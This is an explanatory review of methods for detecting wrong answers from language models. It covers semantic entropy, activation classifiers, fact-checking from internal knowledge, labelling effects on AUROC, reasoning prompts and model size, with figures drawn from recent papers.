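A user is more likely to care about the model's accuracy when it answers only a given share of questions, those with the highest confidence scores. This accuracy depends on how many questions the model gets right overall, as well as on how well the method ranks right answers above wrong ones. A method with an AUROC of about 0.8 might, at one threshold, keep 70 percent of right answers and 25 percent of wrong ones. At that threshold, a model that gets 65 of 100 questions right would answer about 54 and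 be right on 84 percent of them, while a model that gets 8 right would answer about 29 and be right on 20 percent.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

A model that is guessing tends to guess differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. The difficulty is to count differences in meaning without counting differences in wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) proposed a solution called semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed further. It has three steps:

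1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten replies at temperature 1.
2. Group replies with the same meaning. A second language model checks whether each of two replies implies the other, given the question, and puts them in one cluster if so.
3. Work out the share of the probability in each cluster, and compute the entropy of those shares.

With P(Cᵢ) as the share of cluster i, the formula is

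SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) ln P(Cᵢ)

In the full version, P(Cᵢ) is the sum of the probabilities of the replies in the cluster, divided by the total for all clusters. A simpler version counts the replies in each cluster instead, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

Suppose a model answers the coke question ten times, and the replies fall into four clusters:

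| Meaning, in million Btu per short ton | Replies | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 28.0 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 26.0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 22.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.17 |

The value ranges from 0, when all ten replies mean the same thing, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when they all differ in meaning. A value of 1.17 indicates considerable doubt, even though the most common answer is right.

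The entropy depends on how the replies are clustered. If one of the five correct replies was "12,400 Btu per pound" and the second model failed to match it with the others, the entropy would rise to 1.42. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, some replies to a question about the launch of a television service gave the full date and others gave only the year. The clustering separated them, so the method flagged a correct answer.

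"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions without supporting passages. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, reached 0.691, and P(True) reached 0.698. Semantic entropy requires ten extra replies and a series of comparisons for each question, which is a lot of computation for a model running on a phone.

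### Classifiers trained on internal activations

Each layer of a model produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. Researchers can record these vectors for many questions, label the answers right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. Once trained, the classifier works without reference answers or multiple replies to the same question.

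Reported results vary widely. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) gives AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.96 for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the best layer for each model and dataset. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, got 0.67 for Qwen2.5 7B on 500 TriviaQA questions, also with the best layer. Farquhar and colleagues got an average of 0.687 with a classifier of this kind, and it did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. A classifier can learn what wrong answers look like in one dataset, so a high score on that dataset is weak evidence that it will work on new questions.

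Activations are available before the model writes its first word, so a program could use them to decide whether to run a search instead of letting the model answer. But the early signal Roy and colleagues found was weak, with an AUROC of 0.63 for Qwen2.5 7B. They also tried to correct wrong answers by shifting the activations along the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones, but this corrected none of them in seven models at six strengths. Simhi and colleagues corrected some errors by adjusting internal values, so the failure may be specific to changing a single layer at a single position.

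### Fact-checking from internal knowledge

The same signals can be used to judge a claim that someone else wrote. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, gave models single claims, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", without supporting documents or the question that the claim answered. They compared 18 methods on nine datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini.

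INTRA, the method the paper proposes, trains a classifier on each of the model's middle layers and combines the results. It had the highest average AUROC, 0.733, compared with 0.720 for asking the model for a score and 0.688 for sequence probability. Giving the model search results before asking for the score raised the AUROC of that approach to 0.775. The much larger GPT-4.1 reached 0.840 without searching, so a small model's stored knowledge seems to be the main limit.

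INTRA's small lead also depended on the model being tested. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on claims that Llama had written, and it did best with Llama. With Phi-4-mini, three other trained classifiers did better. Sequence probability and perplexity failed on the most obscure subjects, where a small model is most likely to be wrong. When asked for a score in languages other than English, models refused or gave a similar non-answer in up to 58 percent of cases.

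### How faulty labels distort the score

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels that divide the answers into right and wrong. If labelling errors have nothing to do with the method under test, they pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that are in fact right. Now pick one answer with each label. With probability a(1 − b) both labels are correct, and the first answer has the higher score with probability A. With probability b(1 − a) both labels are mistaken, and the figure is 1 − A. In all other cases the two answers are both right or both wrong, and the figure is one half. Adding these up gives

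measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b)(A − 0.5)

With the earlier example's grader, which accepts 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74 on a model that answers half the questions correctly. On a model that answers 8 percent correctly, the measured AUROC falls to 0.63, because most of the answers the grader accepts are wrong. The grader's errors make the method look much worse on the weaker model, though it works equally well on both.

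Labelling errors do more damage when they are related to the detection method, because they can favour one method over another. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) identify answer length as the main cause in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong, and long answers also have low sequence probabilities, so the two measures agree for a reason unrelated to truth. When they used answer length as the warning sign, it was competitive with real detection methods under labels based on wording or embeddings, but came last under labels from model graders.

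*The Illusion of Progress* shows the size of the distortion for a small model. These are AUROCs for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open without worked examples:

| Method | ROUGE-L labels | Model grader's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

The first two methods measure how widely the model's internal vectors spread. Semantic entropy is the worst of the four methods with ROUGE-L labels and the best with the model grader's labels. Perplexity looks very good with ROUGE-L labels but is only slightly better than chance with the grader's. Because the choice of labels changes the results this much, newer work such as *CHORD* (2026) uses a model grader, and has it separate abstentions from false answers before reducing the labels to two.

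Model graders can also share a bias with the method they test. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style might affect both a grader's verdict and a model's stated confidence, which would be harder to notice than an effect of length.

### Clusters of right and wrong answers

Ricco and colleagues studied how repeated answers to the same question are arranged in embedding space. They wrote 100 questions about recurring events, such as who won the Booker Prize, and asked each one about both 2020 and 2022, which gave 200 prompts. Ten base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits, answered each prompt 150 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the 300,000 replies, and a small embedding model converted each reply into a vector of 384 numbers.

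Right answers to the same prompt tended to lie closer together than wrong ones. For 87.6 percent of prompts, the two patterns of distances differed more than they did with randomly shuffled labels. But the groups overlapped heavily. The average distance between a right and a wrong answer was only 1.13 times the average distance within a group, so distance alone could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

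They therefore used Fisher discriminant analysis on labelled replies to find the direction in the 384-dimensional space that best separates right from wrong. Along this direction, the ratio rose from 1.13 to 7.26. But with 384 numbers per reply and at most 150 replies, some direction will nearly always separate two groups, so the direction needs to be tested on replies that were not used to choose it.

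For that test, the program placed each new reply along the direction and assigned it to the group whose internal distances it matched better. Trained on two thirds of the replies to a prompt, it agreed with Claude's labels on 87.2 percent of the rest. The average F1, which here combines the share of flagged replies that were wrong with the share of wrong replies that were flagged, was 90.7 percent. Most of the gain came from the first 30 to 50 labelled replies per prompt. All five models below 10 billion parameters had an F1 above 91 percent, while four of the five larger ones were below 90.

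These figures are less impressive than they look, because 80.9 percent of the replies were wrong. Labelling every reply wrong would give an accuracy of 80.9 percent and an F1 of about 89. For Mistral 7B, 87.6 percent of the replies were wrong, so labelling them all wrong would be slightly more accurate than the method, which scored 86.8.

The labels are another limitation, because Claude assigned them from the question and reply without a reference answer. They matched human verdicts in 87.9 percent of 1,000 cases. Some of the 2020 questions also had no winner, since the pandemic cancelled Wimbledon and the Eurovision Song Contest that year.

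The study also covers only prompts that a model sometimes gets right. Ricco and colleagues dropped a prompt if a model gave fewer than five right replies or fewer than five wrong ones. This removed 22.3 percent of the prompts, including any that a model always got wrong. They conclude that hallucinations come mainly from failures to retrieve knowledge the model has. That conclusion doesn't follow from prompts chosen this way, and five right replies in 150 could be lucky guesses among a few well-known names. Simhi and colleagues used a much stricter test and attributed most errors to missing facts.

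The method needs labelled replies to the same question, so somebody must already know the answer. It could save researchers work when sorting thousands of replies, but it can't warn a user about a wrong answer to a new question.

### Uncertainty that does not reach the answer

A model may show internal signs of uncertainty but express none in its answer. An informal experiment looked for this in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and a Qwen2.5 model of similar size. It used pairs of questions, such as one asking for the freezing point of water at standard pressure and another asking for it on "Planet Xylon". The experimenter converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there, and added up the probabilities of words such as "unknown" and "fictional".

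On the fictional questions, this total rose sharply at layer 11 in Llama and at several layers in Qwen, then fell in later layers. The models still gave ordinary-looking answers. Replacing one Llama component's output with the same component's output on the real question reduced the total by about 14 percent, which suggests that the component contributes to the signal. A similar replacement in Qwen reduced it by 7 percent.

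This evidence is weak. The experiment used few prompts, had no larger model for comparison, and included common words such as "made" and "up" in its word list. The component in Llama responded to the invented words themselves, so it may only detect rare tokens. If so, it would react to "Xylon" but not to a question about an obscure person with an ordinary name, and most closed-book hallucinations are of the second kind.

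### Step-by-step reasoning

Prompting a model to reason before answering makes it more accurate but can make its remaining errors harder to detect. When Cheng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice science questions, step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy from 90.5 to 97.7 percent but lowered the AUROC of its answer probabilities from 0.86 to 0.77. Because the reasoning leads up to the answer, the model gives that answer a high probability whether or not it is right.

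They then tested eight detection methods on free-form answers and summaries, mostly with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning prompts lowered the AUROC in 440 of 768 set-ups. They report that methods based on the model's own assessment were affected most. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, one model cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", gave a wrong title, and raised its stated certainty from 0.2 to 1.0. Methods based on repeated answers were affected less, since the right title still appeared in 3 of 15 samples.

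The overall effect is modest, because chance alone would lower the AUROC in about half of the set-ups. It also depends on the labels. In Cheng and colleagues' breakdown of seven of the methods, AUROC fell in 66 percent of set-ups with labels based on matching text, but in only 53 percent with labels based on meaning. Reasoning changes how a model words its answers, so some of the apparent loss may come from the labelling.

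### The same wrong answer every time

A model can give consistent replies that are all wrong. If all ten replies to the coke question were "28.0", the semantic entropy would be 0, the same as for ten replies of "24.8". Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't help with consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training text. They aim it at answers that are wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations.

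Token probabilities also miss errors that the model makes with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples of wrong answers with high probability and low semantic entropy, to questions the model could answer correctly under another prompt. Simhi and colleagues counted the same kind of error. A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because many correct answers have low certainty and would be rejected first.

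Classifiers trained on the model's activations could in principle catch consistent errors, because they learn from labelled mistakes of every kind. But they scored lower than semantic entropy in tests by Farquhar and colleagues, who infer that arbitrary errors make up much of the total. Rephrasing the question might expose an error that depends on the wording, but the user needs an outside source to catch a misconception that the model repeats under every wording.

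### Differences between model sizes

The evidence that these signs are weaker in small models is clearest at the very smallest sizes. Roy and colleagues measured two of them on TriviaQA in seven models, and their results table gives these AUROCs:

| Model | Accuracy | Activation classifier | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 117 million | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
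| Pythia, 410 million | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Token probabilities become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones as models grow to about 1.4 billion parameters, and then the improvement levels off. The 160-million-parameter model gave only 48 right answers, so its AUROC is uncertain by about 0.09 either way and may be no better than chance. The right and wrong labels came from exact match, and errors in them would lower the weakest models' scores most.

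In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026), the AUROC of perplexity for detecting wrong answers to a set of commonsense questions was 0.55 in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and only 0.59 in one with 8 billion. The best method rose from 0.59 to 0.67. *SELFDOUBT* reports that stated confidence is a noticeably weaker signal of wrong answers in a 4-billion-parameter model and generally improves with model size up to 120 billion.

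How well agreement between answers reveals errors seems to depend less on model size. Farquhar and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81 for semantic entropy in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports AUROCs on TriviaQA of 0.79 for Qwen3 4B and 0.82 for Qwen3 8B, a difference that could be due to chance. The subject of the questions mattered far more, since the AUROCs for the same two models were 0.61 and 0.64 on MMLU, a broad academic test.

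*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) reports similar results for Phi-3 models of 3.8 to 13 billion parameters, but it measures detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. On this measure, random flagging scores about the same as the share of answers that are wrong. The smallest model got 65 percent of its NQ-Open answers wrong, so random flagging would score about 0.65. The method scored 0.69, which left little detection ability to lose.
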